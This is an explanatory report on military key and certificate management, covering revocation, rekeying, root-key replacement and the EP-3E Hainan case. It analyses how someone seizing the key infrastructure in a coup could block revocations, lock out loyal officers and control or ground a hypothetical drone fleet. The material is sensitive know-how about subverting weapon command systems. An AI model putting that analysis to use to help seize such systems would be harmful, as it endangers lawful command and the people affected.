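# Revoking and recovering military command keys when a usurper controls the key infrastructure

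## What are keys, certificates and roots of trust, and who controls them?

Modern armed forces use cryptographic keys to control which orders, users and software their machines accept. A key is a string of bits that a device feeds into a mathematical procedure. Whoever holds the right key can read a unit's radio traffic, or issue a command that a missile battery or a drone will treat as genuine. Keys get lost, stolen and copied, so every force needs a way to declare a key invalid before it expires (revocation) and to replace it. The key infrastructure consists of the people, sites, devices and networks that generate, certify, load, distribute and revoke keys.

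The usual procedures assume that the organisation running this infrastructure is the rightful one, but a coup or a disputed succession can make that assumption false. A usurper, meaning a person or group that holds power without lawful title to it, may take over the key infrastructure. The office that would normally cancel a misused key then works for the usurper who is misusing it. Whether lawful control could be restored depends on the details of ordinary key management, much of which published civilian standards describe.

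### Shared secrets and key pairs

In the simplest arrangement, sender and receiver hold copies of the same secret key, which both scrambles and unscrambles messages. American police and ambulance radios work this way, according to *The Who, What, When, Where, How, and Why of Encryption in P25* (2024), a beginner's guide from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. But every holder can do whatever any other holder can. If a thousand drones share one radio key, a message encrypted with it shows only that some holder sent it, and a single captured drone may give the key away. *Recommendation for Key Management* (2025), a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, therefore treats a shared key as proof of the sender only where each pair of users has its own key.

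Key pairs avoid this by using two related keys. The owner keeps the private key secret and hands out the public key. Working out the private key from the public one is infeasible in practice. To sign an order, the owner's device uses the private key and the order's text to compute a short string, the digital signature. Anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches both the text and the key, and the check fails if even one character of the order has changed. A drone that stores only public keys can therefore verify orders, but an enemy who takes it apart can't use those keys to forge them.

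### Certificates and root keys

A public key is a number that does not identify its owner. A certificate is a signed statement that a given public key belongs to a given person, office or device, and it includes the dates between which the statement is valid. A certificate authority signs certificates and declares them revoked. *Internet X.509 Public Key Infrastructure Certificate and Certificate Revocation List (CRL) Profile* (Cooper, Santesson and colleagues, 2008) specifies the format in general use on the internet. Cooper and colleagues note that certificates can be sent over untrusted networks and kept in unprotected storage because a receiver can check the authority's signature independently.

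That check requires the authority's own public key, which may come in a certificate signed by a higher authority. The chain of certificates ends at a root key. A device stores the public half of the root key and trusts it without further proof. Standards call this stored half a trust anchor. *Trust Anchor Management Requirements* (Reddy and Wallace, 2010) states that a trust anchor "represents an authoritative entity", and the glossary in NIST's draft defines it as "an authoritative entity for which trust is assumed".

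A device has to assume that its root key is trustworthy, because no calculation can establish this. A root certificate is usually signed with its own key, which protects the contents against tampering but doesn't guarantee that they were genuine to begin with. Confidence in the key therefore depends on how it was installed. Typically, as Reddy and Wallace describe, an administrator compares a short digest of the certificate with one obtained from an authoritative source by a route outside the system. An earlier draft of the same document, the Internet Engineering Task Force's *Trust Anchor Management Requirements* (2010), requires that at least one party have power over each device's trust anchors from first set-up. Whoever sets up the device thus chooses whose signatures it will accept. The draft also warns that someone who steals a root private key can issue bogus certificates or install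 rogue trust anchors. Replacing a device's root key, with or without the current holder's consent, is a harder problem.

### Expiry and revocation

A certificate expires automatically on the date written into it, but the authority can decide to revoke it earlier because the holder has left the post or because somebody else may have obtained the private key. The authority usually announces this in a revocation list, a dated and signed list of the serial numbers of revoked certificates, which devices fetch or receive at regular intervals. Cooper and colleagues give hourly, daily and weekly lists as examples, and point out that a revocation reported just after one list goes out does not reliably reach devices until the next. Devices can shorten the delay by checking each certificate with an online service, but they must trust the service and be able to reach it.

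Under NIST's guidance, an owner who wants a registered key revoked informs the key infrastructure, which revokes it. In most designs, then, the office that certifies a commander's key can also revoke it, although Cooper and colleagues allow an authority to delegate its revocation lists to a separate issuer.

### Loading, changing and erasing keys

Keys reach military equipment by hand or over a link. A fill device is a portable unit that loads keys into radios, receivers, vehicles and weapons. NIST's online glossary lists several models under *fill device*. US forces use fill devices to load keys from a system led by the National Security Agency, according to Headquarters Marine Corps' *Key Management Infrastructure* page.

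Rekeying means replacing the keys in a device. CISA's *Encryption Key Management Fact Sheet* (2023) describes rekeying public-safety radios by connecting them directly to a fill device or by transmitting keys over the air from a central facility. NIST uses the word only when the new key's value is independent of the old one. It forbids federal systems to compute new keys from old ones, since an adversary who had obtained one key and knew the method could compute all later keys. Even an independent key doesn't help if it is sent encrypted under a key the adversary already has. To account for this, NIST recommends re-keying after a compromise only "provided that the re-keying scheme itself is not compromised".

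Zeroization is the deliberate erasure of the keys in a device, for example when a crew is about to abandon a vehicle. The US government definition, reproduced in the National Security Archive's *Cyber Glossary*, covers both fill devices and the equipment they load keys into. A zeroized radio's hardware still works, but it needs new keys. Somebody usually has to bring them by hand, because the radio no longer holds a key for decrypting new ones sent to it.

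### A model fleet

No armed force operates the following fleet. It is an invention with round numbers, useful for working through examples.

- The fleet has 1,000 drones, and each stores one root public key. A single certificate authority holds the matching private key and uses it to sign command certificates and revocation lists.
- A command certificate is valid for 30 days.
- A new revocation list is due every 24 hours.
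- Headquarters and all the drones share a radio key, which changes weekly. Headquarters sends each new radio key encrypted under the current one.

Real systems have more layers, such as intermediate authorities and separate keys for protecting other keys in transit. In the simple version, a revocation may not be published until the next list, up to 24 hours later. A stolen command key that nobody reports stays usable for up to 30 days. A drone that misses one weekly change of radio key cannot decrypt the next one either, so unless headquarters repeats the missed transmission, a technician has to visit it with a fill device.

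Suppose that the fleet commander, 12 days into the life of certificate number 207, orders a drone to return to base by 18:00. The order passes through these steps:

1. The commander's terminal adds the date and a running order number to the text, signs the whole with the commander's private key and attaches certificate 207.
2. The headquarters radio encrypts the package under this week's radio key and transmits it. The drone decrypts it with its own copy of that key.
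3. Using the root public key in its memory, the drone checks that the certificate authority signed certificate 207.
4. The drone compares the date with the certificate's 30 days and finds that 18 remain.
5. The drone takes its most recent revocation list, confirms that the authority signed it and that it is less than 24 hours old, and looks for number 207. The number is absent.
6. With the public key inside the certificate, the drone verifies the signature on the order.
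7. The drone confirms that the certificate covers flight orders and that it has not already carried out an order with this number, and turns for base.

NIST specifies the certificate and signature checks for any recipient of signed data, and the check against the list comes from Cooper and colleagues. The order number stops an enemy from replaying a genuine order recorded earlier. A date alone would be a weaker safeguard because, according to the IETF draft, some devices have no reliable source of time. A drone with a wrong clock would also misjudge expiry.

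The model has no rule for a drone whose latest revocation list is more than 24 hours old. Published standards do not settle this either. Cooper and colleagues require a "suitably recent" list but let local policy define the term.

### Authentic, authorised, lawful

Someone who asks whether the order was valid may have any of three questions in mind.

- Is this message authentic? That is, did the holder of a particular private key sign exactly this text?
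- Does the infrastructure authorise its signer? That is, has the certificate authority given this key holder permission to issue such orders, and not withdrawn it?
- Is the infrastructure in lawful hands? That is, do the people who hold the root private key and run the authority answer to those whom the constitution and the laws entitle to command?

The drone establishes authenticity by verifying the signature on the order, but only in a limited sense, since a thief with the commander's private key would pass the same test. It establishes authorisation from the certificate, the dates and the revocation list. It has no information about lawful control. A signature check, Verify(public key, message, signature), returns "accept" or "reject", and the identity of the person holding the private key is not among its inputs. If a junta takes over the certificate authority on Monday night and changes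 no keys, a certificate that the authority signs on Tuesday passes every check that one signed before the takeover passed. A stronger algorithm would make no difference, because the lawful custodian and the usurper would sign with the same key.

As a check on legality, a drone could also be built to refuse any new command certificate that lacks a second signature from the supreme court. This would make a seizure harder, because the usurper would need both keys. But the drone could verify only that someone had signed with the court's key, not that the lawful judges still held it.

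NIST cautions that a signature can provide evidence of where information came from, but a legal finding that someone is bound by it involves other elements. Cooper and colleagues state that their standard prescribes no legally binding rules or duties. Legal and political commitments about weapons concern people and institutions. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) reports that the states parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty restricting particular kinds of arms, have affirmed that autonomous weapons must operate within a responsible chain of human command and control. A chain of certificates can match that chain of command when someone sets it up and later diverge from it.

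CISA's *Operational Best Practices for Encryption Key Management* (2020) describes two small-scale police cases in which criminals obtained valid keys. In one, drug dealers used a stolen police radio to follow an operation against them. The agency noticed that arrests had dropped, but it learned the reason from a confidential informant. It then disabled the radio remotely and changed the keys in all its devices. In the other, criminals paid a radio shop employee, who had one of a city's fill devices, to load the city's keys into their own radios. Both cases were breaches of secrecy and involved no false orders. The lawful owner also still ran the key infrastructure in both, so the police agency in the first case could order a change of keys as soon as it knew. A government that has lost the infrastructure may be unable to give that order, even if it knows exactly what has happened.

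### Who counts as a usurper

The word "usurper" means only that someone lacks the legal right to hold power, whatever their aims, conduct or popularity. A brutal government may still be the lawful one. The legal right depends on the state's constitution and statutes and on the bodies entitled to interpret them, and in a crisis those bodies may disagree or be under threat.

Suppose a parliament votes to remove a president. The president declares the vote void and dissolves the parliament, and each side names its own chief of defence. Both chiefs might hold unexpired command certificates for the model fleet, one from before the crisis and one issued that morning. Each side would call the other the usurper and ask the certificate authority's staff to revoke the other chief's certificate. The staff would have to take a position on a constitutional dispute, perhaps within hours and before any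 court had ruled. Doing nothing would also be a choice, since the drones would keep accepting orders from both chiefs until one certificate expired or appeared on the revocation list.

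## How are compromised command keys revoked and replaced in normal times?

In ordinary times nobody disputes who the rightful commanders are, so the staff of a key infrastructure only have to learn which keys an enemy or a thief may hold and replace them quickly. The United States is the best documented case, thanks to several published policies and one leaked damage assessment. Its forces handle shared keys and certificates differently. A radio keeps no list of cancelled shared keys, so the only way to cancel one is for everyone who holds it to load another. A certificate authority can cancel a certificate by announcement, but every device that might rely on the certificate must then receive the announcement and act on it.

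### Who runs the American system

The Key Management Infrastructure (KMI) supplies keys to the US armed forces, the intelligence agencies, other federal agencies and some allies. DOT&E, the Pentagon's office for operational testing, describes it in *Key Management Infrastructure (KMI)*. The National Security Agency (NSA) operates the sites that house KMI's core nodes, and client nodes around the world connect to them. A client node is a computer with a printer and a barcode scanner, where staff order and receive keys. They load the keys into a fill device such as the AN/PYQ-10 and take it to the equipment. Systems that use the keys include GPS receivers, a military satellite network and the transponders that identify aircraft as friendly.

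KMI is replacing an older system, which the U.S. Navy's *Electronic Key Management System (EKMS) Policy and Procedures* (2017) covers for the Navy, the Marine Corps and the Coast Guard. As of late 2023, the NSA planned to decide in fiscal year 2027 whether to fully deploy KMI's third increment.

Certificates have their own organisation. The Department of Defense's *X.509 Certificate Policy* (2025), whose version 11 dates from 15 December 2025, governs certificates for people, offices and devices on the department's networks. Four groups share most of the work:

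- The office of the department's chief information officer is the policy authority. It approves the working practices of every certificate authority and settles disputes about the policy.
- A program management office operates the root authority on behalf of the NSA.
- The Defense Information Systems Agency runs the authorities below the root and posts certificates and revocation lists.
- The military services, commands and agencies manage the registration authorities, the staff who check identities and handle requests.

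Secret-level networks have a second certificate system under the Committee on National Security Systems (CNSS), an interagency body. The NSA operates this system's root too, according to CNSS's *Instruction for National Security Systems Public Key Infrastructure X.509 Certificate Policy*. Under the 2011 version, the NSA's director also approves every certificate the root issues to an authority below it. The two systems are formally separate, but both policies list contact addresses in suites at 9800 Savage Road, Fort Meade, the NSA's headquarters.

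Both policies cover certificates used on networked computers to sign email and forms, log people in, and identify servers and other devices. Neither describes the command link of any particular weapon, so it is an inference that a weapon that checks certificates, like the drones in the model fleet, would follow similar rules.

### Replacing a shared key

US forces call the replacement of a key supersession. Most supersession follows a calendar. The U.S. Navy manual treats emergency supersession as a category of its own, alongside the regular and irregular kinds. A different instruction, from the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, covers sealed authentication material that two people must handle together. For other shared keys, an emergency replacement takes five steps:

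1. **Report.** Whoever loses a key, or suspects that somebody has copied it, reports this up the chain. The Navy manual has a chapter on incident reports and warns that people who depart from its rules may face prosecution under the espionage laws.
2. **Damage assessment.** Key managers work out which keys the other side may have, for which dates and which networks. They need an accurate inventory of what the unit was carrying.
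3. **Order to replace.** Each key has a controlling authority, the command responsible for it and for the network that uses it. The controlling authority announces the change in a message to all holders.
4. **Distribution.** Holders who already have the next edition in a safe can start using it. The others receive new keys by courier or over the air.
5. **Erasure.** Units zeroize the old key in their equipment and destroy any paper copies.

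All key holders on a network have to switch at the same moment, since a radio with the old key cannot communicate with one that has the new key.

Suppose an enemy captures one drone of the model fleet on the second day of a weekly radio key. Headquarters can't transmit next week's key early, because the enemy could decrypt it with the key in the captured drone. If headquarters shares no other key with the remaining 999 drones, technicians have to visit them with fill devices. Ten technicians who each reach 20 drones a day would need five days. Until a technician reaches a drone, headquarters can talk to it only over a channel the enemy can read.

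### Revoking a certificate

A Defense Department signature certificate is valid for up to three years, compared with 30 days in the model fleet, so a stolen one must be revoked rather than left to expire. The department requires revocation as soon as someone suspects that the private key has leaked. Other grounds for revocation are a reduction in the holder's privileges, a breach of the user agreement, or a request from the holder.

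Holders may request revocation of their own certificates. A device cannot do this itself, so a human sponsor acts for it. Registration authorities can submit requests for anyone else whom their written procedures authorise. There is no grace period. Each request must identify the certificate, give a reason and include a signature or other proof of origin. Holders may sign the request with the private key they believe was stolen, and a thief who did the same would only cancel that key.

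Before approving a revocation, a registration authority checks the requester's identity and authority and whether the revocation is needed. The policy says that an unauthorised person might otherwise revoke certificates maliciously. A certificate authority can also act automatically on requests from an approved database, but it must then cap the number of revocations it carries out in a given time. The policy does not explain the cap, but it would prevent a corrupted database from revoking everybody's certificate at once.

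**How soon.** The certificate authority has one hour from receipt to process a request. The deadline for the next revocation list depends on the kind of authority:

| Certificate authority | Routine list | List after a key compromise |
|---|---|---|
| Online | At least daily | Within 18 hours of notification |
| Offline, for example the main root | At least every 28 days | Within 6 hours of notification |
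| Offline, for internal devices only | At least every 90 days | Within 18 hours of notification |

The authority must post each list no more than four hours after generating it.

If a thief copies the private key for the fleet commander's certificate, number 207, at 09:00 and the commander reports it at 10:00, these limits require an online authority to process the request by 11:00 and issue a list by 04:00 the next morning. If the four hours for posting count separately, the list may not be available until 08:00. The thief could then have had 23 hours to sign orders, even if everyone in the infrastructure met their deadlines. In practice the authority might well be faster, since the policy also requires it to publish lists "expeditiously" after a compromise.

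Many military units have no steady connection, so every authority must publish revocation lists that devices can store, and online checks are optional. Under the policy, the user of the system and the official who accredited it decide how often a device must fetch a new list. If they temporarily cannot get revocation data, they must either reject the certificate or knowingly accept the risk of using it, which according to the policy may be necessary "to meet urgent operational requirements".

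The model fleet had no rule for a drone whose latest revocation list is more than 24 hours old, and the department's policy leaves the same choice to people. A drone cannot weigh an operational need, so someone would have to program the decision in advance. If the drone rejects every order once its list is stale, an enemy can put it out of action by jamming its radio for a day. If it keeps accepting orders, it may obey a commander whose certificate the authority revoked the day before.

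When the facts are unclear, an authority that supports suspension can put a certificate on hold instead of revoking it. The certificate appears on the revocation list, but a registration authority can restore it later, which it may not do after a revocation. Anyone in the holder's chain of command may request a suspension or restoration. The registration authority reviews each suspended certificate at least monthly.

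### When an authority itself is compromised

The higher up a compromise occurs, the more has to be repaired. If a registration authority's key leaks, the certificate authority revokes that official's certificate. Investigators then establish when the leak may have begun, and the certificate authority revokes every certificate that the official approved after that date.

If a certificate authority's key leaks, the authority above it revokes its certificate and publishes the revocation immediately. Managers at both levels notify the chief information officer's office. Devices that receive the revocation stop accepting everything the compromised authority has signed, including the certificates of people whose own keys are not compromised. The department then has to set up a replacement authority and issue those people new certificates.

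A root authority has no authority above it to revoke its certificate. The Department of Defense therefore prescribes a different remedy. The old root certificate has to come out of every application that trusts it, and a new one has to arrive through a secure out-of-band channel, a route that does not depend on the suspect system. Acceptable routes include the following:

- Officials load the new root certificate onto a smart card or other token and deliver it securely.
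- Users check the new certificate's digest against a copy from an authenticated outside source. A digest posted next to the certificate does not count, because a forger could replace both.
- Users download the new certificate from a website that has a currently valid department certificate of at least equal assurance.

The website would be of little use after a root compromise unless its own certificate came from a different root. The policy sets no deadline in hours for replacing a root, though it sets several for revocation lists. Replacement time would depend on how many devices there are, where they are, and whether anyone can reach them.

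Because a root is so hard to replace, the department guards its private key closely. The root's equipment may not connect to any other equipment, by wire or radio. Any access to it requires at least two people in trusted roles. The department may keep at most two backup copies of the private key, and one of them has to be at a backup site.

An authority can also lose the ability to revoke without losing its key, for instance in a fire. It then reports to the chief information officer's office, which may declare the key compromised, order new keys and certificates throughout, or allow more time for repairs.

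### The EP-3E on Hainan

On 1 April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with a US Navy EP-3E electronic surveillance aircraft over the South China Sea. The damaged aircraft landed at a military airfield on the Chinese island of Hainan with 24 people aboard. The fullest account of what happened to its keys is the U.S. Navy and NSA's *10th Anniversary Edition EP-3 Damage Assessment*, a secret report from July 2001. The Intercept made the report public with its 2017 article *Snowden Documents Reveal Scope of Secrets Exposed to China*, which drew on files leaked by the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden.

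The crew landed about half an hour after the collision and left the aircraft some 25 minutes later. In the air they threw out an estimated 95 per cent of the keys and codebooks, along with three of their four fill devices. Sixteen keys and codebooks stayed on board. The crew tore up the paper by hand and scattered the pieces, but American experts later showed they could reassemble key tape torn this way. Some of the pieces were missing when China returned the aircraft.

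The crew also left behind sixteen voice and data encryption devices. They had zeroized all of them, and the investigators considered the erased keys unrecoverable. Losing the machines themselves mattered less, because the NSA assumes that an enemy will eventually capture some of the equipment it issues and designs it so that nobody can read the traffic without the current key. All the models left on board had fallen into foreign hands before.

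Some of the exposure was avoidable. The investigators concluded that the crew had time to throw out everything sensitive, and mainly blamed minimal training in emergency destruction for what stayed on board. The aircraft also carried nearly a month's worth of keys and codebook pages that would not take effect until well after its scheduled return. The squadron owned electronic fill devices that could have held the necessary keys and erased them quickly, but did not put them on this flight.

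NSA headquarters first asked its representatives in Okinawa, where the flight had started, to help identify the keys on board, but an accurate inventory was hard to get. The same day, 1 April, the NSA instructed the controlling authorities to supersede all the affected keys. Its staff made sure replacements were already in the region or could be produced and shipped quickly, and arranged to send keys over the air where possible. The controlling authorities had replaced every key but one within 15 hours of the landing.

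The exception was the GPS worldwide key, which military receivers used to check that GPS data was genuine. US Space Command, its controlling authority, took until 12 April to replace it. According to the U.S. Navy and NSA, the key had about 250,000 users, some of them in partner countries, and nobody had replaced it worldwide ahead of schedule before. For those 11 days China could in principle have used the key to feed false positions to American receivers, although the investigators found no sign that it did. Space Command had learned from earlier operations in Europe to give users the next editions of the key in advance, and the investigators said this made the replacement possible.

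The controlling authorities in the Pacific replaced their regional keys in less than a day, while Space Command needed 11 days for a global one. Space Command took longer because its key had more holders and the task was new, not because of the cryptography. A state replacing a root key across all its forces would face the same problem Space Command had with GPS, probably in a harder form, because every device would need a new root rather than just the next edition of a key it already used.

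Replacing the keys also did not protect messages already sent. If China had recorded American traffic on 31 March and 1 April and pieced together the torn keys, it could have decrypted that traffic. The NSA asked the controlling authorities what they had transmitted on those two days. They answered that the weekend traffic was mostly tactical reports that would soon be out of date. The investigators rated the overall damage from the lost cryptographic material as low.

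The only difference from the five-step outline was that the keys were changed before the formal damage assessment. The assessment team formed only 26 days after the landing, and the crew's memories had faded by the time it interviewed them. On the first day, damage assessment consisted of quickly listing everything that might have been aboard and assuming that China had all of it.

The 15-hour figure comes from a team that included NSA staff, so the agency was partly judging itself. But the report also contains blunt criticism of failures elsewhere, including poor training and "systemic complacency" over sensitive information, which makes the favourable parts easier to believe. The larger limitation of the case is that the compromise happened at the edge of the system. The crew were trying to keep the keys from a foreign state, and everyone who had to order or deliver new keys worked for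 the same government as the crew.

### Steps that assume loyal officials at the centre

Most of the steps above work only if the people who run the infrastructure are loyal to the lawful government. The published procedures name the offices that act but include no way to check whether those offices are loyal, so the assumptions in the right-hand column are inferred from the procedures.

| Step | Who acts | What it assumes about the centre |
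|---|---|---|
| Reporting a lost key or certificate | Crew, unit or certificate holder | The officials who receive the report act on it |
| Listing the keys at risk | Unit and NSA | NSA staff look for the right keys and share what they find |
| Ordering early replacement | NSA and controlling authorities | They are willing to lock out the person misusing the key |
| Producing and distributing new keys | NSA and local key accounts | New keys go to lawful users and to nobody else |
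| Zeroizing equipment | Crew or unit | Nothing, if they can do it by hand |
| Approving a revocation | Registration authority | It judges honestly who has authority to ask |
| Signing and posting the list | Certificate authority | The list is complete and names only certificates that deserve it |
| Checking the list | Receiving device | The device accepts any list with a valid signature, so it inherits the previous assumption |
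| Revoking a compromised authority | The authority above it, reporting to the chief information officer's office | The higher authority is not itself in the wrong hands |
| Replacing a compromised root | Root operators and those who deliver the new certificate | The new root belongs to the lawful government |

Zeroization is the only step a unit can complete alone, and the unit's equipment then needs new keys from the centre.

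The policy contains safeguards against dishonest staff. Two people must be present when an authority generates or activates its signing key, an independent party checks how the key was generated, and auditors visit most authorities every year. These measures make it hard for one corrupt employee to act unnoticed, but they offer less protection if both people take orders from the same superior. The Department of Defense also exempts authorities that issue certificates only to internal devices from the two-person rules for signing keys. Under the same policy, a supervisor may remove anyone who works for a certificate or registration authority from their duties. The removal takes effect as soon as the supervisor gives notice, which can be oral, with written confirmation to follow.

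## What does a usurper gain by controlling the key infrastructure?

A usurper who takes over the certificate authority can block the revocation of supporters' command certificates, because the drones of the model fleet accept only revocations signed by that authority. If a parliament or a supreme court declared the certificates void, the drones would have no way to check the declaration. They would also reject a revocation list signed by a new authority that loyal officers had founded.

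Devices would reject a revocation list from the lawful government because of the checks that Cooper and colleagues specify. A device first confirms that the list comes from the authority that issued the certificate, or from a separate list issuer that the certificate names. It then checks that the list's chain of certificates ends at the same root key as the certificate's own chain. These checks normally stop outsiders from cancelling other people's certificates, but after a takeover they also stop the lawful government, which no longer controls the issuing keys.

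A separate revocation list issuer gives the lawful side only limited help. If its staff stay loyal, they can revoke existing certificates that name it as their list issuer, but the usurper can issue new certificates that name a different one.

The usurper can also undo earlier revocations. Under the standard, a revoked certificate must stay on the list until after it expires, but a drone that checks only the latest list can't detect that an entry has disappeared. *Preparing for and Responding to Certification Authority Compromise and Fraudulent Certificate Issuance* (Turner, Polk and Barker, 2012), a NIST bulletin, describes an intruder who signs false lists that make fraudulent certificates appear good. The intruder may also alter the logs to hide which lists were improper. In the model fleet, a general whom the government dismissed last week for plotting could regain command as soon as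 the drones received a new list that omitted the general's certificate.

### Revocation against loyalists

The same powers let a usurper lock out loyal officers. Department of Defense rules would do little to prevent this. Infrastructure staff may revoke a certificate without warning and need not tell the holder afterwards, so an officer might find out only when a machine rejects an order. The department's cap on automatic revocations does not cover those that staff approve themselves. If a certificate authority's automatic audit system fails, the authority must stop all work except revocation. That rule makes sense if revocation is safe without supervision, but it would not be safe under a usurper.

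Suspension, which anyone in an officer's chain of command may request, could serve a usurper just as well. The officer may ask for the certificate to be restored only if the officer requested the suspension, and may not use the suspended certificate's private key as proof of identity. These rules protect the department when a thief has the key, but if a loyal colonel's superior joins the usurper and has the colonel's certificate suspended, the colonel needs someone else in the chain of command to request its restoration.

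Engineers have studied this danger in a civilian system, the Resource Public Key Infrastructure (RPKI). Its certificates show who holds which blocks of internet addresses, and network operators use them to check routes. In *From the Consent of the Routed*, Heilman, Cooper and colleagues warn that the RPKI's design lets central authorities revoke any address blocks under their control without the holders' consent. They propose tools that would at least make such changes visible. A revocation has wider effects when it is made higher up the chain. If each military service had its own certificate authority, a usurper who distrusted the navy could disable all the navy's command certificates by revoking its authority's certificate.

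### What each kind of key allows

How much a usurper gains depends on the kind of key. Housley, Ashmore and Wallace (2010), in *Trust Anchor Management Protocol (TAMP)*, set out a way to change the root keys stored in devices. Ashmore worked at the NSA, and the three wrote the protocol mainly for cryptographic hardware. They describe what a thief could do with each kind of key. From the weakest to the strongest:

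1. **The key of one person or device.** The thief can sign whatever the holder could sign, but can't issue certificates.
2. **An identity key.** This is the root key for ordinary certificates. The thief can issue certificates that every device storing the key will accept. Any limits stored with the key still apply, for example on the security clearances that those certificates may grant.
3. **A management key.** Devices use it to check instructions about their own configuration. The thief can reconfigure every device that stores the key and, if the key covers firmware (a device's built-in software), install different firmware. The device still refuses to let this key grant wider powers than its own or remove the top-level key.
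4. **The top-level key.** A device has at most one, which Housley and colleagues call the apex trust anchor. The thief can configure the device at will and sign any type of message. The protocol offers one possible way back, an optional recovery key.

A usurper inherits these powers without having to steal anything. The difference between an identity key and a management key matters especially because a drone's firmware contains its rules for checking orders. A usurper with only an identity key has to satisfy those rules, but one with a management key that covers firmware could install software that ignores revocation lists or trusts a different root. The model fleet's root key is an identity key because it signs only certificates and revocation lists.

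### Six functions

A usurper may hold only part of the infrastructure. *Adverse Actions by a Certification Authority (CA) or Repository Manager* (Kent and Ma, 2017), an analysis of the RPKI, distinguishes people who hold a signing key from people who only publish or carry signed files. Whoever runs the publication site, or sits on the network between it and the user, can delete or damage a file or withhold a newer version. The private key is normally needed to revoke a certificate, add a new file, or change a file so that it still passes the checks. A higher authority can do all of these things, because it can reissue the lower authority's certificate with a key of its own.

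The table applies this distinction to command keys and adds key generation and loading. The table is inferred from the published standards and policies, and a particular force may divide the functions differently.

| Function | What control of it permits | What stays out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| Root key | Create and revoke authorities and, through them, commanders; if it is also a top-level key, replace root keys and firmware | Devices that receive no messages; systems with a different root; officers' own private keys |
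| Issuing authority | Issue command certificates, revoke those of loyalists, restore those of allies | Certificates from other authorities; protection from revocation by a loyal root |
| Key generation | Copy new shared keys and supply them to one side only | Keys already in loyal hands; signing keys that officers' own tokens generate |
| Key loading | Decide which equipment gets new keys; install a different root where the equipment allows it | Equipment that technicians can't reach; valid signatures without a signing key |
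| Publication of revocations | Delay, delete or withhold a list; leave an old one in place | Adding a certificate to a list or removing one |
| Delivery network | Block lists, orders and new keys, for everybody or for chosen units | Forging signed messages; stopping couriers and radio links outside the network |

An issuing authority may also hold keys that decrypt old messages. The Department of Defense stores a copy of every person's decryption key, partly so that investigators can read encrypted files. Two registration officials must act together to retrieve a key for a third party, but nobody has to tell the key's owner. With two cooperative officials, a usurper could read loyal officers' encrypted email, including messages from before the takeover.

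The department forbids stored copies of signing keys, so the usurper can't sign with a loyal officer's existing key. But the usurper could issue a certificate with the officer's name and a different public key, and a drone would accept orders signed with the matching private key. A human recipient who had kept the old certificate could notice that the public key had changed.

Splitting the functions between different people can help the lawful side. In the RPKI, an address holder who runs the publication site can inspect what the higher authority has signed before posting it. Loyal publication staff in a military system could refuse to post a list that revoked loyal officers, at least until the usurper replaced them or found another route to the devices. To guard against dishonest publishers, each RPKI authority also signs an inventory of its current files so that users can notice if one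 is missing, but a usurper who ran the authority could sign a false inventory.

### The model fleet over 30 days

Suppose a takeover happens just after the drones have received the day's revocation list. The loyal fleet commander holds certificate 207, which has 18 days left. A general on the usurper's side holds certificate 230, a 30-day certificate that the authority issued that morning.

The usurper may have seized the certificate authority or only the network. A usurper who controls the authority publishes the revocation lists. If the usurper controls only the network, the authority stays loyal and revokes certificate 230 at once, but the usurper blocks the list and any loyal orders from reaching the drones. The designers have programmed the drones either to keep accepting orders or to stop accepting them when the latest list is more than 24 hours old.

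| Day | Usurper publishes, either setting | Usurper blocks, drones keep accepting | Usurper blocks, drones stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The usurper revokes 207 and sends a new list | The general's orders get through and the loyal commander's do not | The general's orders get through and the loyal commander's do not |
| 1 | Drones in contact accept orders only from the usurper's officers | Drones rely on the old list and accept the general's orders | Drones reject all orders |
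| 18 | No change | 207 expires, and the loyal authority can issue a successor | No change |
| 30 | The last certificates from before the takeover expire | 230 expires, and the usurper can't renew it | No change |

When the usurper publishes the lists, drones in contact receive them on time, so the setting makes no difference to them and the usurper benefits either way. The setting matters for drones that the loyalists can isolate. Suppose loyal troops hold an airfield with 50 drones and keep them off the network. If the drones are set to keep accepting orders without a new list, the loyal commander can use them until day 18, when certificate 207 expires and only the usurper's authority could issue a successor. If they are set to stop, they are useless after one day. With the second setting, the usurper could also ground the whole fleet by publishing no lists.

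The radio key gives the loyalists one small advantage. A loyal station that has the current key and hears the weekly change can decrypt the new key. To exclude such stations, the usurper would have to send technicians to every drone. Until then, the loyalists could read the usurper's orders to the fleet, although the drones would reject orders from the loyalists.

When the usurper only blocks, the two settings have very different results. If drones keep accepting orders, the general can command them for up to 30 days without the certificate authority's help. A shorter certificate lifetime would reduce this period, but also the time that isolated loyal units could operate.

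If drones stop working without a fresh list, the general can control them for only one day. Letting the new list through would lock the general out immediately, and blocking it would halt the fleet once the old list expires. Loyal technicians who can reach a drone, or a loyal transmitter within range, can supply a fresh list. The drone then works for another 24 hours, but only for officers whom the loyal authority recognises. The general cannot supply a fresh list because the loyal authority signs them. However, a halted fleet may be all the general wants. If the general's infantry already hold the capital and the drones were the government's best means of responding, jamming the network for a day would be enough.

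If drones stop accepting orders when they lack a fresh revocation list, the advantage generally goes to whoever can sign new lists. If they keep accepting orders, it generally goes to whoever can stop new lists from reaching them. The designers have to choose a setting without knowing which of these the lawful government will be able to do.

Under the procedure from Cooper and colleagues, a device initially treats a certificate as good. If it finds no usable list, it reports the status as "undetermined", and what happens next depends on the application. Kent and Ma say that RPKI software may keep using a list after its replacement was due. If a new list is blocked while the previous one is still current, there may be no error message, so the loyal side might not learn of the problem on the first day.

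### Limits on the usurper's power

A device that is out of contact, such as a drone on a distant mission or a radio in a locked store, keeps its old keys and its old list. The usurper may not find out which devices have accepted a change. Housley and colleagues give the example of a GPS receiver that can't transmit and instead shows the result of an update on a display. The usurper then needs the crew to report what the display shows, and the crew may be loyal to the government.

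Loyalists may also hold private keys that the usurper needs. If loyal staff controlled a backup site and could activate its copy of the root private key, both sides could sign with the same key. In the model fleet, where the root key signs the lists directly, the drones would follow whichever list was newer. The two sides could keep revoking each other's officers, and the side with the better connection to the drones would have the advantage.

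The usurper also depends on technical staff. The hardware that holds a certificate authority's signing key works only after staff enter activation data, such as a passcode. Under the Department of Defense policy, staff must memorise this data or store it away from the hardware. Soldiers who seize the building and the machines therefore don't automatically have a working certificate authority. If they can find the staff, they may be able to force them to cooperate.

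If the staff flee or refuse, no new lists appear. The drones then behave as they do when someone blocks the list, except that neither side can issue new certificates. If the drones keep accepting orders, both sides' existing certificates work until they expire. If they stop, nobody commands the fleet after the first day. The department selects the staff partly for "loyalty to the United States", but the officials who appoint them could be the usurper's own. Past coups are better evidence of whether staff would refuse than certificate policies are.

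### A stolen key and a captured institution

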